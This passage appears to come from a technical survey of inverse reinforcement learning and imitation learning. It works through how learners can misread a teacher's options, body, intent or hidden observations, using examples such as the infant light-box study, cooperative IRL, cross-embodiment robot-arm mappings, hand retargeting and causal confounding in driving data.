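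| Learner's mistake | Best option open to the teacher? | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she lacked | No | 0.228 |
| Both | No | 2.059 |

The first two losses cancel exactly. When the teacher would give the same demonstration from either set, swapping the real and assumed sets turns a loss into an equal gain. A mistake can therefore help by making the learner more confident in the right answer. The losses don't cancel this way when the learner misreads the blanket, because an adult who cares only about the light would have acted differently with free hands.

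The median loss was zero in every row. The mean in the last row is large because of a few severe failures, the worst with a loss of 24.7. These happen when the teacher's choice is the worst of the options the learner imagines she had, so the learner infers the opposite of what she wants. This cannot happen if the imagined options include all of her real ones and at least one of those was worse than her choice.

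Suppose a teacher can take only two routes, one through five squares of lava and the other through six, and picks the one through five. The learner initially considers rewards of −1 and +1 per square of lava equally likely, with β equal to 1.

| Squares of lava on the routes the learner considers | Probability that she dislikes lava |
|---|---|
| 5, 6 (correct) | 73% |
| 0, 2, 5 | 0.6% |
| 0, 2, 5, 6 | 2% |

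Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. It barely helps in this example. A learner that considers all four routes still infers with near certainty that the teacher likes lava, because it assumes she turned down two better routes. The light box has the same problem. If the learner assumes that an adult whose hands are occupied could have used one, it mistakes a constraint for a preference. To avoid this, it has to find out what the teacher's body allows.

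A teacher may also fail to consider some options. In a fifth grid, the simulated teacher considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might because the word "goal" suggests an end. The learner wrongly assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. This one mistake led to a badly wrong estimate and a loss of 0.666. These experiments all used simple grids, mostly with random choice sets, so they show how the mistakes work but not how often they would occur with real people.

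### Teachers who want to be understood

The calculations so far assume that the teacher acts as if nobody were watching. But the adult with the lamp was demonstrating for the infant, which may explain why infants who knew they could light the lamp by hand still did so with their heads.

Two of the original authors later took this view. Király and colleagues criticise the first explanation as unfalsifiable in its original form, because both copying and not copying counted as signs of rationality. They turn instead to natural pedagogy, the theory that infants treat eye contact and child-directed speech as signals that an adult is about to teach them something worth learning. On this theory, infants who see an adult with occupied hands learn that touching the lamp turns it on. If the adult's hands are free, the odd choice to use the head suggests that they are also supposed to touch it that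 way. An infant who has learned both will use a hand and then its head, as most of the copiers did.

The theory predicts that infants will not copy the head action if they just happen to see it. Király and colleagues found that infants copied it mainly when the adult had communicated with them, which neither motor resonance nor distraction predicts. The sparse verbal cues in Heimann's studies might therefore explain why fewer children copied when the adult's hands were free, but not why so many copied when the adult's hands were occupied.

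Adults do change their behaviour when they teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who first works out what an observer would infer from each trajectory j, assuming that she was just doing the task. She then favours trajectories that would lead the observer to the true reward R:

$$P_{\text{showing}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{observing}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}.$$

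A higher α means that she tries harder to pick the clearest trajectory.

Suppose two equally short paths lead to a goal, one over white tiles that everyone knows are safe and one over an orange tile that is either safe or loses the walker 2 points. Someone just doing the task takes each path half the time if orange is safe, but takes the white path 88% of the time if orange is dangerous. An observer who starts with even odds and sees her take the white path should be 64% sure that orange is dangerous. If she is teaching with α = 4 and orange is safe, she crosses the orange tile 96% of the time to show that it is safe. An observer who knows she is teaching and sees her avoid the orange tile can therefore be 96% sure that it is dangerous.

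Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with 60 participants each. They told some participants to do a task and others to show it to a partner, whose success would earn the demonstrator a bonus. In the first experiment, participants moved to one of three goals on a grid. For two of these goals, some routes make the destination clear earlier than others. Participants who were showing the task took one of these clearer routes on an average of 1.82 of three trials per goal, compared with 1.05 for those just doing it.

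The second experiment used coloured tiles that were safe or dangerous. Participants who were demonstrating made detours over several kinds of safe tile and sometimes walked back and forth between them. On average, they returned to a previously visited square 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the other participants.

An ordinary IRL algorithm also learned the rewards better from people who were trying to teach, even though it assumed they were just doing the task. However, Ho and colleagues had restricted it to rewards of zero or less for every tile except the goal. Without that restriction, it might have inferred that someone pacing back and forth on orange tiles enjoyed them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues later argued that pauses, repetition and exaggeration get their special meaning from a shared understanding that the teacher is trying to convey something.

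### When the best lesson is not the best performance

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) treats teaching as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the human has a reason to teach the robot about it. If the human wants coffee, the robot tries to get it for the human instead of learning to want coffee for itself.

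In the main example, the human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. She acts first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and a mixed pair is worth 1, so she makes two staples if she considers only her own turn. A robot that expects this behaviour can infer only that θ is below 0.5. It uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she makes a mixed pair instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot infers that she values both about equally. It then makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

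Staples followed by staples are worth 92(1 − θ), and a mixed pair followed by 50 of each is worth 51, so she should switch from staples to a mixed pair where these totals are equal, at θ = 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, she should make a mixed pair up to θ = 51/92. If she ignored the robot, she would make a mixed pair only at exactly 0.5. These thresholds depend on the robot being able to make 90 of one item or 50 of each, so the best demonstration depends on the learner's options as well as the teacher's. If the robot could make 60 of each instead of 50, she should start making mixed pairs at a θ of about 0.34.

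Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a human who guides a robot around a grid while it runs maximum entropy IRL. When the human maximised her own reward, she went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. When she chose her route to teach the robot, she visited other good areas too. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards in each condition, the robot lost less reward after the instructive routes. Teaching worked best when the robot modelled the human's choices as moderately noisy. If it assumed she acted perfectly, many different rewards predicted the same route, so she could not signal which one was hers.

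In these simulations only the human adapted to her partner. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found a much faster way to compute the best pair of strategies and applied it to larger problems. In their solutions, the human teaches, the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching, and the human gets more reward.

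These two strategies work together only if each side knows what the other is doing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a real human and robot cannot agree on their strategies in advance. A learner that mistakes ordinary behaviour for a lesson will be 96% sure that the orange tile is dangerous whenever the teacher takes the white path. But if the tile is safe, she takes that path half the time for no reason.

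## Robot arms with different numbers of joints: building the mapping explicitly

The infants at the light box had a head and two hands, as the adult did, so it was obvious which of their movements would count as copying her. There is no obvious match when a robot arm with two joints learns from an arm with three. Someone has to decide which of the learner's poses correspond to which of the teacher's, or give the learner a way to work this out.

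### When two behaviours match

Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's formal version of the correspondence problem starts with the states each agent can be in and the actions it can take. A correspondence then consists of two lists of pairs. The first, Φ, pairs states of the teacher with states of the learner. The second, Ψ, pairs sequences of actions, because a learner may need several actions to do what the teacher did with one. Write sα for the state the teacher reaches from state s by carrying out the sequence α, and let a hat mark the learner's states and actions. The lists must satisfy

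$$(s,\hat s)\in\Phi \;\text{ and }\; (\alpha,\hat\alpha)\in\Psi \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; (s\alpha,\hat s\hat\alpha)\in\Phi.$$

In words, corresponding actions from corresponding states must lead to corresponding states.

Many different correspondences can satisfy this condition, as the reversed lever shows. The teacher reaches room x by pushing the lever left, and the learner reaches it by pushing right. One correspondence pairs each room with itself and the teacher's left push with the learner's right push. Another pairs left with left, and the teacher's room x with the learner's room y. Both satisfy the condition, but a learner using the second ends up in the wrong room. Even pairing every teacher state with every learner state satisfies it, since any two actions then lead to corresponding states, but that pairing is as useless as a reward of zero everywhere.

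The lists don't have to be complete, and one state can appear in several pairs. Two robot arms can have a many-to-many correspondence, because each may be able to put its tip at the same point in several poses. In Herman's dolphin experiments, a trainer's two legs corresponded to a dolphin's single tail, and her fingers had no counterpart. The dolphins somersaulted when a trainer somersaulted underwater, and leapt from the water when she pushed herself partly out of it. Nehaniv and Dautenhahn value a detailed mapping like the dolphins' because it carries over to many other movements. They also note that the experimenters, rather than the dolphins, may be recognising the match.

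To choose among correspondences, they add an error measure d. The learner divides what it saw into k stages, each with a sequence of actions and the state that results. It then looks for a correspondence, and for actions of its own, that make the total error as small as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big((s_i,\alpha_i),(\hat s_i,\hat\alpha_i)\big).$$

The number of stages, k, is the granularity. Different choices of d and k produce different kinds of copying, which psychologists name separately. The last column applies each kind to an infant who has seen an adult light the lamp with her forehead.

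| Error measure compares | Granularity | Name | What the infant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Any | Mimicry | Bends down and touches with its head, whether or not the lamp lights |
| Actions and states, subgoal by subgoal | High | Imitation | Lights the lamp with its head |
| The goal state only | Low | Goal emulation | Lights the lamp in any way, such as with a hand |

In IRL, the infant would have to work out from the adult's behaviour whether using the head matters, whereas here the choice of d and k determines this before the learner sees anything.

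### A library of matching moves

*Do as I Do*, by Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn, describes ALICE (Action Learning for Imitation via Correspondences between Embodiments), a program that builds a correspondence by trial and error. The first test used chess pieces, whose "bodies" differ in the moves they allow. *Solving the Correspondence Problem in Robotic Imitation across Embodiments*, by the same three researchers, gives a fuller account.

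Suppose a queen slides three squares east and a knight tries to end up in the corresponding place. ALICE's first component is a library of the learner's responses to the actions it sees, where the learner here is the knight. When the learner first sees an action, a simple generator proposes a response from the learner's own moves, and the learner stores it with its error. When the learner sees the action again, it can reuse the stored response or replace it with a better one.

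The generator for the chess pieces is greedy, meaning it accepts only moves that bring the piece closer to the target. This makes the knight stop short of its target. Its best first move is two squares east and one north, and its best second move leaves it one square from the target. Every further move would take it farther away, so the generator stops there.

The second component searches the learner's past moves for sequences that happen to have the right effect. The knight can reach the target exactly by moving two east and one north twice, then one west and two south. The generator would never propose this sequence, because the second move takes the knight further from the target. But if the knight has made these three moves in a row while copying something else, ALICE finds them in its history and adds them to the library.

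The number of moves the knight needs also depends on granularity. If it has to visit every square the queen slides across, as well as the end point, it needs three moves for each square, or nine in all. A bishop cannot reach even the end point of the queen's slide, because it can never leave squares of its own colour, so the closest it can get is one square away.

Alissandrakis and colleagues simulated robot arms in a flat workspace without physics. The teacher's arm had three joints, and it curled up counter-clockwise and then straightened. The learners' arms had two, three, four or six joints. A learner's error was the distance between the tip of its arm and the tip of the teacher's, a measure that works for any number of joints. The generator turned each joint by a random amount of up to ten degrees.

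The learners with two, three and four joints had a lower average error with the library than with the random generator alone. The three-joint and four-joint learners did about equally well, and the two-joint learner did somewhat worse. The six-joint learner appears only in an illustration, without a measured error. The hardest part to learn was where the teacher's arm was most tightly curled.

Random guessing is a weak comparison, since a learner that remembers its best guesses is bound to do better than one that keeps making new ones. An engineer could instead use inverse kinematics, which computes the joint angles that put the tip at a given point. Alissandrakis and colleagues point out that repeating this calculation can take a lot of computation for an arm with many joints, and that a library can store both its results and random guesses. So the experiment is stronger evidence that a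 learner can build a correspondence from its own attempts than that this is the best method.

### The arm that folded the wrong way

When the researchers scored only the final position, one learner folded all its joints clockwise instead of counter-clockwise, and its tip still ended where the teacher's did. They call this solution unexpected but valid.

For example, suppose both arms have three segments of length 1 and start out pointing right. If the teacher bends every joint 90 degrees counter-clockwise, its segments point up, left and down, and the tip is one unit to the left of the base. If the learner bends every joint 90 degrees clockwise, its segments point down, left and up, but the tip ends at the same point, so the error is zero.

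Halfway through, with each joint at 45 degrees, the teacher's tip is 2.41 units above the base and the learner's is 2.41 units below it. The tips are 4.83 units apart, though each arm is only 3 units long. The clockwise fold would therefore score very badly with k = 2, which also counts the halfway point. Whether that fold is wrong depends on the task. Either fold works if the arm only has to put a cup somewhere, but if there is a wall below the base, only the teacher's fold works.

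Comparing whole poses would also rule out the clockwise fold. *Metric-Based Imitation Learning Between Two Dissimilar Anthropomorphic Robotic Arms* measures both how far apart two segments are and how much their directions differ. If β is the angle between the segments, the difference in direction is

$$\frac{\pi}{2}\,(1-\cos\beta),$$

which runs from 0 for parallel segments to π for opposite ones. In the square example, the middle segments agree, while the first and third differ by the maximum. The paper also illustrates the reverse case, in which a two-segment learner that misses the teacher's end point resembles the teacher more than one that hits it exactly.

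Comparing poses requires deciding which segments to compare. That study used a simulated seven-joint arm as the teacher and copies with all but three or four joints locked as learners. A table of weights related every segment of one arm to every segment of the other. Alissandrakis and colleagues used a cruder rule for their later arms. They divided the larger number of joints by the smaller, rounded the result to a whole number n, and used every nth joint of the arm with more joints. A three-joint arm is therefore compared with joints 2, 4 and 6 of a six-joint arm. With four joints against three, n is 1, so the rule compares the first three joints of each arm and ignores the fourth, which is nearest the tip.

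These later experiments also changed the learner's body while it was learning. A three-joint arm began with the same proportions as its teacher and shrank to half the length over ten attempts. When the learner matched changes in joint angles, it did well and drew a smaller version of the teacher's pattern. When it tried to match the teacher's paint strokes, it did very badly, because its shortened segments could not make strokes as long as the teacher's. A change in the number of joints would have made the whole library useless, since each entry specifies one angle per joint.

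Robot arms can match each other's movements well even when no teacher has a goal. Alissandrakis and colleagues arranged up to eight arms in a ring, each copying its neighbour's changes in joint angle. The arms all started with random movements and eventually settled on a single action that they repeated together, though the action differed between runs. An observer might reasonably infer a goal that the arms did not have.

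Choosing a measure is no easier when the task involves objects. In *Achieving Corresponding Effects on Multiple Robotic Platforms*, Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and colleagues recorded a person moving three blocks around a table 50 centimetres square. Suppose she moves a block 20 centimetres to the right, starting 10 centimetres from the front edge, and the learner's block starts 30 centimetres from that edge. The learner could move its block the same distance to the right, put it where hers ended up, or put it in the same position relative to the other blocks. If both tables start with the same layout and the blocks move in the same order, the three results are identical, so the learner cannot tell from her demonstration which one she meant. With different layouts, the learner generally cannot satisfy all three. Someone laying a table, for example, probably wants the fork beside the plate, wherever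 the plate is. The system, JABBERWOCKY, has a slot for a module that would choose the measure from the demonstration, but in this version the researchers chose it themselves.

### Learning a mapping from separate recordings

An engineer can also use a training process to pair the poses. The most direct approach is to record both bodies doing the same task and match the recordings moment by moment. But if one body is slower or starts from a different position, there may be no correct pairing of moments.

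Kim, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, avoid this pairing. They still need recordings of both bodies doing the same set of tasks, such as reaching for several goals, but the recordings can differ in speed, length and starting position. Two neural networks learn the mapping. One, f, translates the learner's state into a state of the teacher, and the other, g, translates the teacher's action into an action of the learner. Together with the teacher's policy π they give the learner a policy of its own,

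$$\hat\pi(\hat s) = g\big(\pi(f(\hat s))\big).$$

At each step, the learner works out which teacher state its own state corresponds to, what the teacher would do there, and which of its own actions corresponds to that.

Training has two objectives. First, on the shared tasks, the actions this chain produces should match those in the learner's own recordings. Second, the translated movements should look like the teacher's. Another network learns to distinguish the teacher's real steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state, from the learner's translated steps, and training adjusts the two translation networks until it no longer can. This second objective is close to Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's condition, applied to single actions. When the learner acts, the translation of its resulting state should be the state the teacher would have reached by the corresponding action.

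Kim and colleagues first tested the method in a case where they knew the correct mapping. The teacher and learner were the same two-joint arm seen from different viewpoints, and the learned state mapping had an average error of 0.092, compared with 5.12 for the best alternative. They then paired a two-joint learner with a three-joint teacher. Both arms practised reaching for some goals, and the learner then had to reach for 12 new ones, placed as far as possible from the old ones, using only the teacher's demonstrations. Once translated, these were almost as useful as demonstrations in the learner's own body. For two simulated snakes, one with three links and one with four, the method matched the two joints of the shorter snake with two neighbouring joints of the longer one.

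But more than one mapping can fit the recordings. Suppose both arms practise only reaching for a goal straight ahead, from starting positions on both sides. A mapping that pairs the teacher's left with the learner's left fits these recordings. So does one that pairs left with right, because the task looks the same in a mirror. If the teacher then reaches for something on the left, the second mapping sends the learner to the right. Recordings of both arms reaching for a goal on the left would rule out the second mapping. Kim and colleagues point out more generally that each additional task tends to leave fewer mappings that fit all the tasks, and that those that remain are more likely to work for a new one. Different environments narrow down the possible rewards in much the same way.

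No amount of data helps if no mapping exists. A person with more joints than a robot can still teach it a task that needs only the joints they share, because the mapping can send many of the person's poses to one of the robot's. Kim and colleagues conclude that if the task needs joints that only the person has, the robot can neither find a meaningful correspondence nor imitate the person.

Their method also requires a learner that can already do the practice tasks well, so it cannot be used with a new robot that has no skills. It also cannot be used with a teacher that has never been recorded doing those tasks.

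### Comparing distances within each body

*Cross-Domain Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (Fickinger, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that doesn't require the practice tasks. The learner needs only one demonstration from the teacher and no recordings from its own body.

They start from optimal transport, a branch of mathematics that looks for the cheapest way to rearrange one distribution into another. Normally this requires a cost for moving each point of the first distribution to each point of the second. A pose of a three-joint arm and a pose of a two-joint arm have no obvious distance between them, so Fickinger and colleagues compare distances within each body instead. If two moments in the teacher's demonstration are far apart, the corresponding moments in the learner's attempt should be equally far apart. The measure of how well this works is the Gromov–Wasserstein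 distance:

$$GW^2 = \min_{u} \sum_{z,z',\hat z,\hat z'} \big| d(z,z') - \hat d(\hat z,\hat z') \big|^2 \, u(z,\hat z)\, u(z',\hat z').$$

Here z and z′ are state-action pairs of the teacher, and ẑ and ẑ′ are state-action pairs of the learner. The functions d and d̂ measure distances between the teacher's pairs and between the learner's pairs, respectively. The coupling u gives the amount of each teacher point matched to each learner point, and the minimum is over all couplings in which the amounts matched to each point add up to that point's full weight.

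If a teacher's demonstration has two points 3 units apart and a learner's attempt has two points 2 units apart, the best coupling gives each matched pair a weight of one half. The distances differ by 1, and this difference appears twice in the sum, once in each order, so the total is 2 × 1² × ½ × ½ = 0.5. If the learner moves its points 3 units apart, the total falls to zero.

The learner improves by ordinary reinforcement learning. After each attempt, it computes the best coupling and penalizes each of its state-action pairs by that pair's contribution to the sum. It then adjusts its policy to reduce the penalties and tries again. The penalties serve as the reward, but they measure only how poorly an attempt matches the demonstration. An engineer must also choose how to measure distance within each body, including how much a change in joint angle counts relative to a change in speed.

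Fickinger and colleagues prove a limited guarantee for cases where relabelling states and actions turns the teacher's world into the learner's while preserving all distances, rewards, dynamics and starting positions. The learner does not need to know the relabelling. The policy with the smallest Gromov–Wasserstein distance is then isometric to an optimal one, meaning the distances between the points it visits are the same as for an optimal policy. But it may not be optimal itself, because rotations and reflections also preserve distances.

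With the lever, a policy that reaches the wrong room can pass this test. If both rooms are equally far from the hallway and the two pushes are interchangeable, a learner that goes from the hallway to room y produces the same distances as a teacher who goes to room x. Its penalty is zero, so training gives it no incentive to try the other room. Fickinger and colleagues report that repeating the training from different random starting points finds an optimal policy in practice, but someone must then identify the successful run, which requires some knowledge of the goal.

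A few pairs of points already known to correspond can break such symmetries. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes keypoint-guided transport, a method by Gu and colleagues (2022) that starts from such pairs. For the lever, it would be enough to know that the teacher's room x is also the learner's room x, but someone would still have to supply that fact.

### Copying one motion with a robot hand

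Engineers who want a robot to perform a particular motion often skip the general mapping and translate one recording at a time, a method called retargeting. They choose key points on both bodies, such as feet or fingertips, and solve for the joint angles that put the robot's key points where the teacher's were. This calculation ignores weight, balance and grip, so the robot may be unable to perform the resulting poses in sequence. A second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning in a physics simulator, with a reward for staying close to the retargeted motion. In 2020, Peng and colleagues used this approach to transfer a dog's recorded motion to a four-legged robot.

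In *Do as I Do*, Paliwal, Etukuru and colleagues (2026) transfer human hand movements from ordinary videos to a robot hand with 22 joints. Their system estimates the three-dimensional movement of the hand and the object it holds, then solves for joint angles that match the fingertip positions. The video does not show how hard the person gripped, so these angles alone may let the object slip or place the fingers inside it.

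To correct this, the system searches for better movements in a simulator instead of training a policy by reinforcement learning. Every half second it plans the next three seconds, testing 1,024 variations in each of up to 32 rounds. It scores them by how closely the object and the hand follow the recording, and the object's position counts ten times as much as the hand's. It also penalizes fingers that sink into the object and failures to pick it up or put it down at the right time. This moves the system from mimicry towards matching effects, in Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms.

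Paliwal and colleagues compared their system with SPIDER, an earlier method that also searches for movements in a simulator. A trial succeeded if the average error stayed below 10 centimetres in position and about 29 degrees in rotation.

| Source of the recordings | Number of recordings | SPIDER | *Do as I Do* (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstructed from video | 655 | 25% | 71% |
| Motion capture | 1,352 | 72% | 81% |

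Most of the improvement on video came from having the simulator briefly hold the object in place at the start while the robot hand finds a workable grip. This change alone raised success from 25% to 66%. SPIDER's much better result on motion capture suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working out what the human hand had done, not in the difference between the hands. The two sets also contain different tasks, so the comparison is only rough.

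These success rates measure tracking in simulation, not whether the robot completed a task. A robot holding a jug 10 centimetres out of position may pour the water beside the glass. The researchers also ran ten of the motions on real robot arms and hands, including whisking, pouring and hammering, at about half speed and after aligning the starting position by hand. They do not report a success rate for these runs.

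Suitable videos are scarce. Of 2,000 ten-second clips from a collection already filtered for hands touching objects, only 187 showed a meaningful interaction, and 83 passed every check.

IRL infers a reward from demonstrations, whereas in retargeting the designers write it themselves. Paliwal and colleagues chose fingertips as key points and gave the object a tenfold weight, and their system never estimates what the person in the video wanted. Other methods learn rewards that avoid matching poses one by one, or train on human and robot data together, but a tracking reward applies only to the recording it came from. Paliwal and colleagues acknowledge that their system reconstructs only the hand and one object, and that people's intentions also show in how they deal with the rest of the scene. A robot that tracked a whisking motion perfectly would therefore receive the maximum reward even if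 the bowl were empty.

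## A teacher who sees what the learner cannot

A robot that whisks the air above an empty bowl can copy the teacher's hand movements well enough, but it has no information about the bowl. A learner can miss what the teacher sees even when they have the same body. For example, a self-driving car steers and brakes much as its human driver does, but she may react to something its sensors miss. Unlike the lander players, who misjudged their situation, the teacher here judges hers correctly, and the learner sees only part of it.

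### A pedestrian whom the camera does not show

Suppose a driver regularly passes a crossing where a pedestrian is waiting on 30% of trips. Slowing down reduces the driver's reward by 2 units, and passing a pedestrian at full speed reduces it by 10. If she is Boltzmann-rational, she slows almost every time someone is waiting and about 12% of the time when nobody is, which comes to 38% of trips overall.

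A car learns from a teacher's driving, but a parked van always hides the pedestrian from the car's camera. The recordings therefore show the same situation each time, and the teacher sometimes slows for no visible reason. IRL infers that slowing has a slightly lower reward than driving on, by log(0.617/0.383), or about 0.48. This inferred reward fits the recordings perfectly, although it does not depend on pedestrians.

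| Behaviour | Slows | Passes a pedestrian at speed | True reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 38% of trips | 0.01% of trips | −0.77 |
| Car that slows as often as the driver | 38% | 18% | −2.62 |
| Car that maximises the inferred reward | 0% | 30% | −3.00 |
| Car that maximises the true reward | 100% | 0% | −2.00 |

With the true reward, the car would slow on every trip because someone might be behind the van, but with the inferred reward it never slows. Even with the true reward, the car would do worse than the driver, because it cannot tell when someone is there.

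A learner with a separate weight for each crossing could make a different mistake. At a crossing where someone is waiting 80% of the time, the driver slows on 82% of trips, and the learner infers that slowing there earns a bonus of about 1.5. The car then always slows there, which is safe, but it would keep slowing even after the city built a footbridge and the pedestrians were gone.

### Worldview and teaching risk

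Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, study this mismatch in general. The true reward is a weighted sum of features, w* · φ(s), as in Abbeel and Ng's highway study, here with w* scaled to length 1. The teacher knows all the features, but the learner perceives only Aφ(s), where the matrix A is the learner's "worldview". In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the rest. In the crossing example, the features are slowing and passing a pedestrian at speed, and the car's worldview keeps only slowing.

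A learner can match every feature expectation it perceives and still differ from the teacher in any direction v that A turns into zero. The teaching risk measures how strongly the reward can depend on such a direction:

$$\rho(A; w^*) = \max_{Av = 0,\; \lVert v \rVert \le 1} w^* \cdot v.$$

The risk is 0 if the learner perceives everything the reward depends on and 1 if it perceives nothing relevant. When A only drops some features, the risk is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. The weights at the crossing, −2 and −10, become about −0.20 and −0.98 after scaling, so the risk is 0.98.

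Suppose the learner's feature expectations μ_L, as the learner perceives them, lie within ε of the teacher's, μ_T. Haug and colleagues prove that

$$\left| w^* \cdot (\mu_T - \mu_L) \right| \;<\; \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma(A)} + \rho(A; w^*)\, \operatorname{diam} \mu(\Pi).$$

Here σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A scales any difference perpendicular to the invisible directions, and diam μ(Π) is the greatest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies. If the learner perceives every feature as the teacher does, the risk is 0, σ(A) is 1, and the bound reduces to Abbeel and Ng's ε. Otherwise, the second term can stay above 0 no matter how closely the learner matches what it sees. The bound covers the worst case, so it can be very loose. At the crossing, it allows a loss of 10.4 per trip in the original units, while the car that slows as often as the driver loses 1.85.

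Haug and colleagues also show, under a technical assumption, that when the teaching risk is positive, a truly optimal policy looks suboptimal under every reward the learner can express. For example, a reward that depends only on slowing favours either always slowing or never slowing, so a driver who slows only for pedestrians seems to the learner to make mistakes.

### Choosing what to show and what to explain

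In their smallest example, an agent must step left or right at each turn along a row of five cells with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner perceives only whether it is in the middle cell. The optimal teacher heads right and alternates between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that heads left and alternates between the first two cells visits the middle cell equally often, so it matches the teacher perfectly on what it can perceive but averages −0.75.

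As with the paperclips and staples, the teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating something other than her best performance. If she alternates between the middle cell and the one to its right, she averages only 0.25, but the only other deterministic policy that matches her is the mirror image, which averages −0.25.

The teacher can do more by teaching the learner a new feature, which adds a row to A. She might point out something for a human learner to watch for, or install another sensor on a car. In the row of cells, the teaching risk starts at 1. It falls to 0.77 if the learner can also recognise the rightmost cell, and to 0.45 if it can recognise the leftmost one too.

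Haug and colleagues tested these ideas on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, divided into 100 regions with random rewards. They gave learners random worldviews and had them use Abbeel and Ng's method to match an optimal teacher. As the teaching risk fell, the learners' performance varied less. Many did well even at high risk, particularly when later rewards counted for nearly as much as early ones, because it was then worthwhile for a learner to travel to any good region it recognised.

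They then let the teacher choose from 70 features, always picking the one that reduced the risk most. Over 100 random grids, learners taught this way did significantly better than learners given random features. Choosing features by simulating the learner's next round worked slightly better, but it took far longer and required knowing the learner's algorithm. On a smaller grid with a few very good and very bad regions, the risk-based method usually chose one of those regions first.

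The teacher needs to know her own weights and the learner's worldview to calculate the risk. If she could state her weights to the learner, she could teach the whole reward as a single feature and reduce the risk to zero at once. Haug and colleagues rule this out by limiting which features she can teach. A human driver probably cannot list her weights, but she may know that pedestrians matter and that the van is in the way.

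### When a hidden cause does no harm

Suppose the driver sometimes slows because a song she likes comes on the radio. The car cannot detect the song, but if the song doesn't change the reward for slowing, a car that slows at random equally often gets the same average reward. The pedestrian is a problem because the pedestrian affects both the driver's action and the reward for it.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, turn this distinction into a test. They draw a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and look for backdoor paths, which lead from the action back to its causes and then to the reward. At the crossing, the path runs from slowing back to the pedestrian and on to the reward. If the learner observes variables that block every backdoor path, it can copy how the teacher's action depends on them and get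 the same distribution of rewards as the teacher. Otherwise, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that any policy will match the teacher.

One example uses drone recordings of highway traffic, which show the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights of the car in front. In a simplified version, the traffic and the light each take one of two values, and the driver should accelerate exactly when they agree. In the recordings, a driver who always follows this rule seems to accelerate at random, and a learner that copies this behaviour exactly is right half the time.

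Estimating a reward does not by itself solve the problem. *Causal Imitation Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example in which the driver hears a car horn that the drone does not record. She always responds correctly, so every recorded combination of traffic and action has the same average reward. A constant reward therefore fits the data, and the policy IRL derives from it scores 0.5, compared with the driver's 1.

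Ruan and colleagues combine IRL with the backdoor test. Their learner uses only variables that pass a stricter version of the test. It then considers all rewards of an assumed form and chooses the policy whose worst-case performance relative to the teacher's is best. In a simulated task with two decisions, this method did better than the teacher, and behaviour cloning with suitable variables matched her. The ordinary versions of both methods failed. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the same pattern and attributes the advantage over the teacher to extra knowledge about the form of the reward.

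A learner that fails the backdoor test may still succeed if the data include a surrogate, an observable variable through which the action has all of its effect on the reward. For example, if driving affected the reward only through fuel use, the learner could look for a policy that matches the teacher's pattern of fuel use, provided it could work out from the data how its actions affect fuel use. No such method can help the car behind the van, whose best possible policy with that camera earns −2.00 per trip.

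In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) distinguish causes that only the teacher sees from noise that neither teacher nor learner sees. They separate the teacher's response from the noise by using the earlier part of each trajectory as an instrument, a quantity related to the current inputs but not to the current noise. Their method outperformed earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks. Many causal methods also need the causal diagram, which may not be available, as Ruan, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*.

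### When the learner sees too much

Extra information can also mislead a learner. Suppose the car's recordings include a dashboard light that comes on one step after the driver brakes and goes off one step after she stops braking. In every 100 steps, she brakes once, for ten steps. The rule "brake when the light is on" correctly predicts her action in 98 of those steps, missing only the step when she starts to brake and the step just after she stops. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light stays off until the car brakes. This kind of fault is usually called causal confusion, a name from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine.

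An input can mislead a learner even if the action did not cause it. In another version of the highway example, Zhang and colleagues let the learner see whether the car on its left was braking. That car responds to the hidden tail light and to the weather, which also affects the reward. The driver responds to the light but not to the weather. A learner that treats the other car's braking as a clue to the light therefore reacts to the weather too. The distance between its reward distribution and the driver's was 0.29, compared with 0.002 for a learner that ignored the car on the left.

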